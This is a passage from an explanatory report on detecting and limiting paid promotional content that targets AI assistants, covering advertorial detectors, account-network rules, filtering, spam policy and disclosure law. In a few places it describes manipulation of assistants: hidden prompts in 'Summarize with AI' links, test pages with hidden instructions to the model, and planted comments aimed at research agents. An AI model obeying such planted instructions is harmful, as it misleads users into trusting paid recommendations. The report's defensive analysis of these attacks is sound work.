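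On 731 new pages, the detector found 60 percent of the 229 advertorials and raised no false alarms. Its real performance is probably somewhat worse. When asked how they decided, the people who had labeled an earlier set of pages mainly mentioned disclaimers and page layout, which the detector also uses. Both the labelers and the detector could therefore have missed advertorials without these clues. The detector would also miss most paid articles in respectable newspapers, because their domains aren't risky.

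The typical disclaimer was 96 percent of the way down the page. A program can read small gray type at the bottom as easily as a headline, but an assistant that keeps only the most relevant passages of a page may drop the disclaimer before the model reads the article.

### Titles and wording

When a publisher declares no commercial incentive, a detector has to rely on the writing. Tang and colleagues counted how often certain features appeared in the titles of 28,317 lists that accounts in the Chinese GEO network published on Bilibili in 2026. They compared these titles with those of the accounts' filler posts, mostly reposted news and corporate announcements.

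| Feature of the title | Promotional lists | Filler posts |
|---|---|---|
| Promises a ranking, such as a top ten | 63% | 3% |
| Includes the year | 51% | 10% |
| Repeats the search keyword | 50% | 13% |
| Uses a superlative | 27% | 2% |
| Names a type of buyer or a condition | 16% | 3% |

These large gaps mostly show that lists have different titles from news. A magazine that had tested ten dehumidifiers might well call its article "The 10 best dehumidifiers of 2026", which has three of the five features. The pages that assistants cited give a fairer comparison. Among these, list titles appeared on 86 percent of the pages with at least a broad link to the network, but also on 49 percent of the others.

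The end of an article is somewhat more informative. Among the cited lists, about 45 of the 106 pages from the network or matching its articles (42 percent) repeated a brand name in the closing paragraph, compared with about 84 of the 525 pages with no link to it (16 percent). Only about 35 percent of the pages with this feature (45 of 129) therefore came from the network or matched its articles. Some of the other 84 may be placements from other agencies, but an honest reviewer also has good reason to end by naming the winner.

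Simple rules can still help narrow a search. Bevendorff and colleagues looked for phrases such as "top picks" and "our favorite" in page headings and classified 79 percent of a test sample correctly. But they used the rule to find product reviews, whether or not anyone had paid for them.

### Training a classifier without knowing who was paid

A classifier can learn from many weak clues at once, but it needs examples of paid and unpaid text. Posts with an advertising label can serve as the paid examples, but using posts without one as the unpaid examples introduces errors because, as *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (2024) points out, some are hidden advertisements. Zarei and colleagues (2020), cited in *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026*, estimate that 17.7 percent of the undeclared posts by the influencers they studied were hidden advertisements. If that holds elsewhere,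 nearly one in five "unpaid" training examples would actually be paid.

A test set that relies on disclosures for its labels would hide a classifier's failure to detect undisclosed advertisements, so researchers have to label some of these by hand. *Closing the Loop* (2023) did this for social media posts, and 92 percent of the sponsored posts in its labeled sample had no disclosure. A simple statistical classifier recognized only 29 percent of these undisclosed advertisements. GPT-3.5 performed best of the models tested. Even hand labels are partly guesses, because the labelers can't see the sponsorship contracts.

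According to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025), fixed rules that look for coupon codes or "#ad" are very precise but struggle with less explicit disclosures. Language models can consider more of the context, but in an experiment summarized in *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026*, they too did markedly worse on ambiguous posts, which are the ones investigators most need help with.

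Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by writing the advertisements themselves. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, used 44,727 answers from AI search engines, including 13,996 into which language models had inserted an advertisement. They trained detectors on some of these answers, then had newer models write advertisements for the same products in other styles. The hardest style for most detectors was a subtle mention with factual reasons.

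| Detector | Recall on familiar advertisements | Recall on subtle, factual ones by newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, based on which words occur | 91% | 43% |
| MPNet, which judges pairs of sentences | 93% | 59% |
| MiniLM, which judges pairs of sentences | 94% | 63% |
| BERT, which labels each word or part of a word | 98% | 91% |
| ModernBERT, which labels each word or part of a word | 99.8% | 98.9% |

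A detector's score on familiar advertisements is a poor guide to how it will do after advertisers change their style. The first three detectors looked almost equally good before the style changed. The random forest and another lightweight method lost recall in every new test, which is a problem for anyone who wants to run a detector on an ordinary phone or laptop.

ModernBERT's result is impressive, but finding paid articles on the web is harder. An advertisement inserted into a finished answer may leave a noticeable break in style, while a paid article is promotional from its first sentence. Every version of the test also used the same products and ad-free answers, so the results don't show how the detectors would handle new topics or unfamiliar honest writing.

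*Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024), an earlier study of the same problem, also found that detectors mistook some unpaid answers for ads. These errors occurred on answers that contained advertising-like language, especially when an assistant had reused text from a brand's official website.

### Fake reviews and disagreement between tools

People may not be able to tell whether a review is genuine by reading it closely. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, asked participants to tell real product reviews from reviews written by a language model. Participants were right 50.8 percent of the time, about as often as they would have been by guessing. Language models did no better, and some did worse.

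People distrusted praise and were especially likely to believe fake negative reviews, while models tended to accept most reviews as real and relied on superficial features such as length. An assistant that did the same would be poor at filtering out reassurance content.

These models had no special training for the task, which makes the result less discouraging. Meng and colleagues mention a study by Salminen and colleagues (2022) in which people also struggled but a model trained to detect fake reviews did well. Other studies suggest that such detectors may fail when the model that wrote the fakes is unknown.

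"Fake" in this experiment also means machine-written, which is not the same as paid. Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need to verify purchases, which means relying on evidence outside the text. But a verified purchase doesn't rule out a commercial incentive, because an affiliate who has bought the product still earns the commission.

Tools that score trustworthiness can also disagree with each other. Hilman and Koltai (2026), in *Origins of City Reputation*, scored 100,000 Yelp reviews in two ways. The first used word lists, fixed rules and small pretrained classifiers. The second used agents built on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. One agent scored a review, and another checked the score against quotations from the text.

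| What the tools scored | Rank correlation between them |
|---|---|
| Credibility (concrete, checkable details) | 0.65 to 0.67 |
| Bias (unfair or stereotyped wording) | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| Plausibility (whether the account makes sense) | at most 0.08 |

The disagreement between the tools is relevant to detecting commercial motives, although "bias" here has nothing to do with them. Reviews with general praise such as "great" and "recommend" tended to get high trust scores from the first tool, while the second tool's agents quoted words like "great" and "amazing" as warning signs. The first tool would therefore give a high score to an affiliate's gushing review, and the second might penalize a happy customer's. Hilman and Koltai had no human judgments of the reviews, so they could not tell which tool was right.

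A single example in the instructions may have changed what the agents labeled as biased. When given five sample reviews, including one where an unsupported claim about the best pizza in the city was labeled mildly biased, they found biased wording in 21 percent of reviews. With one example or none, they found it in 7 to 8 percent. An investigator who asks a model to flag promotional text should therefore test several sets of examples before trusting the count.

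### The account rule in GEOHunter

A placement may look like an honest article when read alone, but an account that publishes dozens of them leaves a pattern. To map the Chinese network, Tang and colleagues built a tool, GEOHunter, that looks for this pattern. It starts from accounts that published articles the researchers had ordered, and repeats four steps:

1. A language model reads the titles of an account's articles and proposes the names of possible clients.
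2. A second check keeps only names that are specific, that the articles promote, and that ordinary writers rarely mention.
3. The tool searches the platform for each name and lists every account with that name in a title.
4. A rule decides which of these accounts belong to the network, and the tool goes back to the first step with the new accounts.

The rule accepts an account if it has posted since the start of 2025 and shows at least one of three signals. The first is that the account has written about at least two clients. The second is that one of its titles closely matches a title from another account promoting the same client, meaning the titles are identical or share at least half of their four-character sequences. The third is a burst, meaning the account posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

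The researchers tested the rule on 72 Bilibili accounts that one person had labeled after reading their full lists of articles.

| Human label | Rule accepted | Rule rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Network account (65) | 60 | 5 |
| Ordinary account (7) | 5 | 2 |

Precision and recall are both 60/65, or 92.3 percent. Recall is good, but the precision is only slightly better than the 90.3 percent a rule would get by flagging every account, since 65 of the 72 accounts belonged to the network. With only seven ordinary accounts, the test cannot reliably show how often the rule flags an ordinary account by mistake.

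Honest sites can also match these signals. A hobbyist who reviews obscure dehumidifiers might write about two brands that both happen to be clients, which satisfies the first signal. Honest reviewers of a new phone often publish on the same day because the manufacturer sets the date. News outlets print the same press release under the same headline. The rule accepted 51 genuine news outlets that carry sponsored content, and the researchers then excluded them.

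However, the rule is more selective than the small test might suggest. It rejected about a third of the 3,574 recently active Bilibili accounts found by the searches. The timing of posts provides separate evidence of coordination. For the median lesser-known client on Bilibili, 62 percent of the weeks in which an account was active overlapped with another account's posts about the same client. When the researchers shifted each account's weeks at random, the figure fell to 29 percent. The pattern remained after they removed accounts that the rule had accepted only because of a burst. It was much weaker on the other two platforms, and on 360kuai no client's result was significant after correction for the number of tests.

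Similar clues exist outside China. Papadogiannakis and colleagues found one supposed author's name and photograph on at least 11 advertorial domains. Seven sites that promoted weight-loss products had identical comment threads, including the timestamps. A detector that processes one page at a time can't detect these repetitions.

An affiliate working alone with one website leaves no such evidence. The three WebinarClonesAI reviews might trigger the burst signal if they had appeared on the same day, but that might only be because the vendor gives every affiliate the same launch date.

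### When the network stopped writing rankings

The wording of paid placements is easy to change. The share of the network's Bilibili placements with ranking titles fell from 50 percent in December 2025 to 18 percent by September 2026, while the share with titles phrased as a buyer's question or an answer to one rose from 14 to 22 percent. The network may have been trying to avoid attention, because the Chinese television broadcast about GEO in March 2026 had used ranked lists as its example. Clients may also have wanted something else, and the titles alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

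The bicycle brand that called itself the "king" of road bikes changed its campaign more suddenly. From March to August 2026, 87 of its 118 articles were rankings, but in September only 9 of 80 were. Many of the new articles warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading, then presented the brand's "real" standing. A detector that looked only for ranking titles would have caught 74 percent of the campaign's articles before September and about 11 percent afterward, and one that treated skepticism as a sign of honesty would have done even worse.

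The accounts changed much less. Of the 27 accounts that posted the new articles, 16 had posted rankings for the same brand in August. The number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall after the broadcast. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms screen accounts instead of articles.

An operator could also try to avoid the account signals by giving each client its own account, writing new titles and spreading the posts over several weeks. Evasion is possible this way, but it would take more work than changing a title, because one account in the study promoted 44 clients and separating them would require 44 accounts.

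### Why many flags are wrong

A detector can be accurate and still be wrong about many of the pages it flags. Suppose it catches 90 percent of paid pages and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. These hypothetical rates are close to those of the random forest that Heineking and colleagues tested. It caught 91 percent of familiar advertisements and wrongly flagged about 5 percent of ad-free answers, a figure calculated from its precision.

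The table shows what happens when the detector checks 10,000 pages. The first two shares are close to figures from earlier in the investigation: 11 percent of cited lists recommended their publisher's own product, and 4.5 percent of cited pages came from known GEO network accounts.

| Share of pages that are paid | Paid pages flagged | Other pages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
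| 11% | 990 | 445 | 69% |
| 4.5% | 405 | 478 | 46% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

The detector is the same in every row, but as paid pages become rarer, a larger share of its flags fall on unpaid pages. If advertisers switched to a subtle style and recall fell to 43 percent, as it did for the random forest, only 29 percent of the flags would be correct with 4.5 percent of pages paid.

This is a particular problem for detectors tested on balanced samples. If half of the test pages are paid, the same detector has a precision of 95 percent, and a reader might assume it will stay that high on the open web.

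Requiring a second sign would help a great deal if the two signs were independent. If 4.5 percent of pages were paid, and two independent tests each had these error rates, 94 percent of the pages flagged by both would be paid, though the investigator would miss 19 percent of paid pages. But signs often occur together. An honest "best of" list is likely to have a year in its title, a superlative and a brand name at the end, so counting these as three independent signs would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. An affiliate link and a burst of similar articles from other accounts would be a better combination, because they are different kinds of evidence.

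A detector that is too unreliable to judge one page can still estimate how common paid pages are. If its error rates are known, the investigator can correct for them:

*paid share = (flagged share − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)*

In the second row, the detector flags 8.83 percent of pages, and the formula recovers the paid share of 4.5 percent. But this estimate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the detector flagged 7 percent of unpaid pages rather than 5, the same result would mean that only about 2.2 percent of pages were paid. To distinguish between those two rates, the investigator would need to check a few thousand unpaid pages by hand, many more than the seven ordinary accounts in the GEOHunter test.

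### What a wrong flag costs an honest publisher

There seems to be no good measurement of how much wrong flags harm small publishers, but it is possible to work out which publishers they would harm. One example would be a person who buys dehumidifiers, tests them at home and publishes the results on a site that uses affiliate links to pay for the machines. The titles include "best" and the current year because people search for those words, and each article ends by naming the winner. Nearly every signal based on text or links would count against this site.

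If an assistant stopped using the site, its owner would lose the readers who arrive through AI answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the site earns $2,000 a month in commissions and gets 40 percent of its readers from assistants. The owner would lose $800 a month, enough to buy several machines to test, and might never learn why. A large magazine could publish the same kind of page and suffer less, because many of its readers come to it directly and an operator is more likely to notice if the magazine disappears from the answers.

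The average false-alarm rate hides this unfairness. At an average of 5 percent, an honest site that never recommends products may have no articles flagged, while the dehumidifier tester may have nearly all of its articles flagged. Readers would lose too, especially in a data void, where the flagged page could be the only independent test of a product.

Labels can also be unfair to companies. Tang and colleagues point out that a brand named in placements may not know how its agency distributes them, and they replaced the names of clients and accounts with pseudonyms. Following Chinese advertising rules, they treat an unlabeled promotional article as covert advertising "even if accurate". That is a reasonable definition of undisclosed payment, but under it a correct flag doesn't show that the company is bad or that the article's claims are false.

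## Reducing the influence of paid reassurance

The harm from wrongly flagging a page depends on what the assistant's operator does with flagged pages. If the operator deletes them all, a wrongly flagged reviewer who tests dehumidifiers at home may have to give up their site. The harm is much smaller if the operator only gives the pages less weight or tells readers about the commission. Most remedies for paid reassurance are milder in this way, but they also leave more of the paid praise in place.

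### Filtering and labeling training text

A model developer could identify affiliate pages by their links, which the original crawl still contains, and drop them before training. The developer would lose little text, since Bevendorff and colleagues found affiliate links on only 2.35 percent of pages in a broad crawl. But this rule would delete Wirecutter's product tests along with the "Scam or Legit?" page, and it would keep any paid placement without an affiliate link. A classifier that judged the wording could catch some of those placements, but many of its flags would be wrong.

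Labeling is probably the better option. Before a cleaning program discards the links, it could add a line such as "This page earns a commission on sales" at the top of the text. The model would still learn the product's price and features, and it might also learn that pages with this line praise nearly everything. Adding the line would take very little work, but the evidence that it would help is indirect. The tag that Slocum and colleagues put on their invented documents affected when a model brought up the claims, which doesn't show that a commission label would make a model trust a page's claims less.

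A developer could also train a model to weigh motive, using exercises like the earlier example of the honest reviewer and the affiliate. The model would read a reviewer's record and one favorable review, then estimate the chance that the firm is sound. Training would reward answers near 80 percent for the honest reviewer and near 51 percent for the affiliate. Many of the exercises should involve honest reviewers, because otherwise a model could do well by distrusting everyone. The skill still might not transfer to real web pages, which don't come with a record of how often the publisher praises bad firms.

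### Counting a campaign as one source

Assistant operators can act faster than developers, because they can filter retrieved pages without retraining the model. One such filter would merge copies of a claim. Schuster and colleagues' experiment supports this approach, since a second copy of a claim swayed models far more than a second named source did.

Deciding which pages are copies is harder. Tang and colleagues found that 14 percent of the Chinese network's placements had a title nearly identical to one on another account. One template, for a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. Merging pages by title would remove this repetition. But the bicycle brand's 1,185 placements had 716 different titles, so an assistant that merged only exact matches could still count one paying client's placements as hundreds of sources.

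Timing is another clue. Many of the copies between platforms came from fixed pairs of accounts, and the median copy within such a pair appeared 32 minutes after its original. An operator could treat accounts that repeatedly copy each other as one source. This would do little harm to honest publishers. If forty newspapers print the same agency report, there is still only one report, and merging the copies doesn't imply that anyone was dishonest. The newspapers could lose visits, though, if the assistant links to only one of them.

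An operator could also check an account's history. On Bilibili, 68 percent of the network's main accounts published a placement as their first article, and 96 percent had published one within 90 days. None had posted ordinary content for a year beforehand, so a rule that ignored accounts until they had done so would have excluded all of them. It would also exclude every honest newcomer for a year. GEO vendors could respond by preparing accounts in advance or buying old ones. The network already includes 250 accounts with old registrations that first posted in 2024 or later, and 69 that became active again after at least a year without posting.

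Reviewing the busiest accounts by hand may be the cheapest measure. 116 accounts, most of them on Baijiahao, published 27.5 percent of the placements. Baidu is in a good position to do this because it runs both Baijiahao and Wenxin, which took 41 percent of its citations from Baijiahao in the test with 14 clients.

For licensed businesses, operators could put official records ahead of all other sources. Before an assistant names a casino, a program could look it up in the register for the customer's country. This check could have stopped ChatGPT from praising the ten casinos on the Greek regulator's blacklist. It requires a current register for every country, and it wouldn't help with a product like WebinarClonesAI, which needs no license.

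### Scoring sources against one another

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, propose a filter that needs neither a register nor a list of trusted sites. It scores each page by how well its claims agree with those of the other pages:

1. The assistant retrieves pages for a question and splits them at random into two groups.
2. A model summarizes each group and breaks the summary into single claims.
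3. The model checks every page against the claims from the other group. It records whether the page supports each claim, contradicts it or takes no position. A page therefore has no influence on the claims used to score it.
4. Each page gets a score based on how its positions match those of the other pages.
5. The assistant drops the pages below a threshold and writes its answer from the rest.

In the fourth step, a page earns a point when it takes the same position on a claim as another page. It loses a point when its position on a second claim matches the other page's position on a third. This subtraction removes agreement that would occur anyway. A page that supports every claim matches other pages' positions as often across different claims as on the same claim, so it scores zero on average.

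If both pages take a position on every claim, the expected score for a pair is:

*expected score = 2p(1 − p) × a × b*

Here *p* is the share of claims that are true, and *a* and *b* measure how informative the two pages are. A page's informativeness is its chance of supporting a true claim minus its chance of supporting a false one.

For example, suppose the earlier reviewers assess claims that all have the form "this firm is sound", and half of the claims are true. The honest reviewer supports 80 percent of the true claims and 20 percent of the false ones, for an informativeness of 0.60. The affiliate supports 95 percent of the true claims and 90 percent of the false ones, for an informativeness of 0.05.

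| Pair of pages | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Two honest reviewers | 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.18 |
| An honest reviewer and an affiliate | 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| Two independent affiliates | 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.001 |

In their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues dropped pages that scored below 0.06. If most reviewers are honest, the affiliate would score below that threshold and the honest reviewers above it. A publisher who wants to appear in the answer therefore does best by finding out what is true and reporting it. Jiang and colleagues prove versions of this result under their assumptions.

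The researchers assume that a publisher benefits from being included in the answer, whatever the answer advises. This fits affiliates badly, because an affiliate earns money only if the reader buys, so an honest warning that gets into the answer earns it nothing. The method may still filter out the affiliate's praise, but it gives the affiliate little reason to write honest reviews.

In the main tests, each question came with seven pages. Four were accurate, one was accurate but thin, one was plausible but false, and one was false and contained hidden instructions to the model.

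| How the model wrote the answer | Correct, Natural Questions | Correct, ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| From all the pages | 25% | 16% |
| From claims that most pages supported | 39% | 38% |
| From pages that passed the filter | 72% | 77% |

These are large gains, but a language model wrote the pages, and the questions were about facts such as names and dates. On 43 questions with mostly real web pages, the filter raised accuracy from 46 to 66 percent. In that test, deceptive pages scored 0.047 on average, almost as high as the lowest-scoring group of truthful pages (0.049), so the method had trouble telling ordinary misleading pages from honest ones.

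### When many sources collude

Jiang and colleagues also tested collusion by adding four pages that contradicted every claim. A simple majority rule gave these pages the highest scores, and only 9.5 percent of the final answers were correct. The new method scored the pages near zero and got 74 percent of the answers right.

However, the researchers had lowered the threshold from 0.06 to 0.01 for this test. The truthful pages scored only about 0.03, so the usual threshold would have removed them too. An operator would have to know that a set of pages was polluted, or find a threshold that works whether or not it is.

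Pages that contradict everything are also unlike a GEO campaign, whose articles praise one client and rank its rivals lower. Suppose there are two honest reviewers and five copies of one placement, and the placement supports half the claims regardless of whether they are true. The copies agree with each other on every claim, and on half of all unrelated pairs of claims, so each pair of copies scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Averaging over the other pages gives these scores:

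| Page | Copies counted separately | Copies merged first |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reviewer | 0.18 / 6 = 0.03 | 0.18 / 2 = 0.09 |
| Placement | (4 × 0.5) / 6 ≈ 0.33 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.06, the filter would keep the placement and drop both honest reviewers. Merging the copies first reverses the result. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicates violate their assumptions and recommend removing them beforehand. Placements written separately from the same brief would be harder to merge. If ten pages make a claim and one page contradicts it, the method favors the ten unless the operator has already given the one page more weight.

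The scoring costs about $0.07 per question, or $70,000 for a million questions. Jiang and colleagues suggest running it on a sample of questions and using the results to build a reputation for each source. That would also help with obscure firms, since a site's record on other subjects could count when few pages discuss the firm.

### Google's spam policies and their enforcement

Search engines can act before an assistant retrieves a page. Search Engine Land reports that Google's spam policies used to define spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into ranking content highly. The current policy page adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the change, made on 15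 May 2026, added no new rules but clarified that the existing ones also cover AI-generated answers. On the same day, Google (2026) announced a guide for site owners that corrects what it calls misconceptions about GEO.

The more specific rules were written for ordinary search and fit paid mentions poorly. Google treats a paid article as spam if its links pass ranking credit to the client, and it allows paid links that carry a "sponsored" or "nofollow" tag. But a GEO placement can work without any link, because the client only needs the assistant to read its name. The rule against mass-produced pages could apply to a content farm, but a single $250 mention on an otherwise useful page seems to fall only under the new general wording.

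Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* points out that nobody outside Google knows how the company distinguishes earning a mention from engineering one. Google began a spam update under the revised policy in June 2026 but has not explained how it will detect manipulation of AI answers.

The difficulty is clearest for comments planted on popular pages, which Zhang and colleagues studied. These comments can read like real advice, and they sit on pages that assistants already use. Search Engine Journal reports that the researchers tried excluding user-written sources, screening them with a language model, and checking the finished report for unsupported claims. None of these defenses stopped the attack without making the results worse for users. Excluding user-written sources is especially damaging because they made up 17 to 23 percent of the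 pages the three agents retrieved.

Moderators could start by checking more often the user-written pages that an assistant retrieves for more than one question on the same topic. In the same research, Co-STORM retrieved only 54 such pages across 11 topics. Moderators would need the assistant's operator to tell them which pages these are.

Some evidence suggests that Google can reduce the reach of self-ranking lists. Ray's *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?* (2026) describes sites with such lists that lost visibility in Google's results starting in mid-January 2026, by 29 to 49 percent where it gives a figure. But the lists may not be the reason. They made up about 0.6 percent of blog articles both on the site that lost the most visibility (191 of about 30,000) and on the one that lost the least (10 of 1,700). Many of the sites had also expanded quickly and used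 other risky tactics, and Ray found a few sites that lost visibility without relying heavily on such lists.

Other companies describe narrower measures. OpenAI said it had removed the clones of Russell & Bromley and Dunelm from its search index, which does not address later clones. Google has added context labels to some Reddit material in AI Overviews, according to Search Engine Journal. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft report about "Summarize with AI" links that contain hidden prompts meant to make a user's assistant recommend a particular company.

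### What disclosure laws cover

In the United States, the FTC's Endorsement Guides call for clear disclosure when someone recommending a product has a financial connection that readers would not expect, such as a commission. Since October 2024, a separate FTC rule has banned fake reviews and paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive. It also bans companies from presenting review sites they control as independent. A company that ranks itself in a list on its own blog may not break that rule, since its name is on the page.

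The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans fake consumer reviews and paid editorial content that doesn't make the payment clear. It also requires search services to disclose payments for a higher ranking. That duty covers payments to the search service, while a GEO client pays an agency or a publisher. In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans fake reviews and reviews that hide an incentive. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover.

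Tang and colleagues explain that China's Advertising Law requires advertising to be recognizable to readers, and that a 2024 enforcement guide applies this rule to online articles that promote products without a label. After the television broadcast of March 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against misuse of AI. A later bulletin named malicious GEO marketing as a form of AI data poisoning. The bicycle brand stopped relying on rankings in September, the same month a bulletin was issued, but the timing alone doesn't show that the bulletin was the reason. Tang and colleagues note that regulators have targeted individual vendors and articles, not the networks behind them.

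Even when a publisher complies with disclosure rules, an assistant's users may not see the disclosure. For example, an affiliate can put a commission notice on a review, but an assistant can repeat the praise without the notice, and users who don't open the review won't see it.

### Labeling commercial ties inside the answer

Wen and colleagues propose disclosing commercial ties in the assistant's answer. A label would appear when a page in the model's search results, or a page cited for an important claim, shows an unambiguous sign of a commercial tie, such as an affiliate code, a link marked "sponsored" or machine-readable funding information. The label would include a short note that a commercial tie doesn't make a claim wrong. Operators would set the detector to avoid false alarms, even if it then missed more ties, and test different wordings on users. Wen and colleagues also want users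 to have an option to see alternative evidence, and the companies that run assistants to be subject to disclosure rules like the FTC's.

Wen and colleagues discuss the main objection to labels, which is that a detector can miss fewer commercial ties only by raising more false alarms. A label may also reduce trust in accurate pages as much as in misleading ones. Critics therefore prefer that platforms act against manipulation directly. Wen and colleagues reply that labelling errors are a reason to label only clear cases rather than to leave commercial influence hidden.

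That reply leaves out what readers may infer from a missing label. Suppose 20 of 100 cited pages have a commercial tie, and a very cautious detector labels five of them and no others. Then 15 of the 95 unlabeled pages, or about 16 percent, have a tie. Readers who take a missing label to mean independence would be wrong about all 15. Without any labels, they might have been suspicious of every page.

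The program would also tend to miss the ties that are hidden. It would label an affiliate who marks every link properly but miss the Chinese network's unlabeled articles. Wen and colleagues worry that publishers who hide their motives already do better than those who disclose them, and the label could add to that advantage. A partial solution would be to show a separate message on pages where the program found no tie, explaining that there could still be one. The user tests should ask people what they assume about a page without a label, as well as whether they understand the label.

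Labels might also appear or disappear with small changes in a question's wording. Wen and colleagues put 30 questions and a paraphrase of each to seven models. All three Gemini models cited a different set of sites after every paraphrase, while GPT-4o did so after 13 percent of them. Some of this may be chance, since the researchers do not report how much the sites changed when they repeated a question word for word. Regular audits could cheaply track how often labels appear. Wen and colleagues estimate that 10,000 automated queries cost between $50 and $325, depending on the service.

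### What a user can ask

A user can't see how an assistant filters its sources, but can ask better questions. Researchers have tested instructions close to several sensible habits.

| Habit | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the firm by name | Tang and colleagues, one stock adviser | 19 of 25 answers mentioned its penalty |
| Ask only for firms that the model is confident exist | Fractl, nine models | Eight models listed an invented firm in at most 4% of runs |
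| Ask the model to consider who profits | Wu and colleagues, real advertisements | A modest improvement in 8 of 12 combinations of model and prompt |
| Warn the model that advice may be manipulative | Robinson and colleagues, shopping | The loss from bad advice fell from 46 to 21 points |

Researchers wrote the prompts in all four tests, so the results don't show how well the habits work for ordinary shoppers. The warning also made models less successful when the advice was good. Asking the model to rate its sources before it answers helps too, but only a little.

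These tests did not include asking directly about penalties and complaints, which seems worth adding. Someone considering an investment firm could ask which regulator licenses it, whether any authority has penalized it, and what its customers complain about. They could then ask who published each cited page and whether the publisher earns money from a sale. "I found no penalties" is a weak answer if the firm is new or the assistant didn't search.

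Some checks don't depend on the model. The user can open a cited review, scroll to the bottom for a commission notice, and look for an affiliate code in the "buy" link. For a licensed business, the best check is to look up the name on the regulator's own website, since three of the ten assistants in the Dutch gambling study listed unlicensed casinos as legal.
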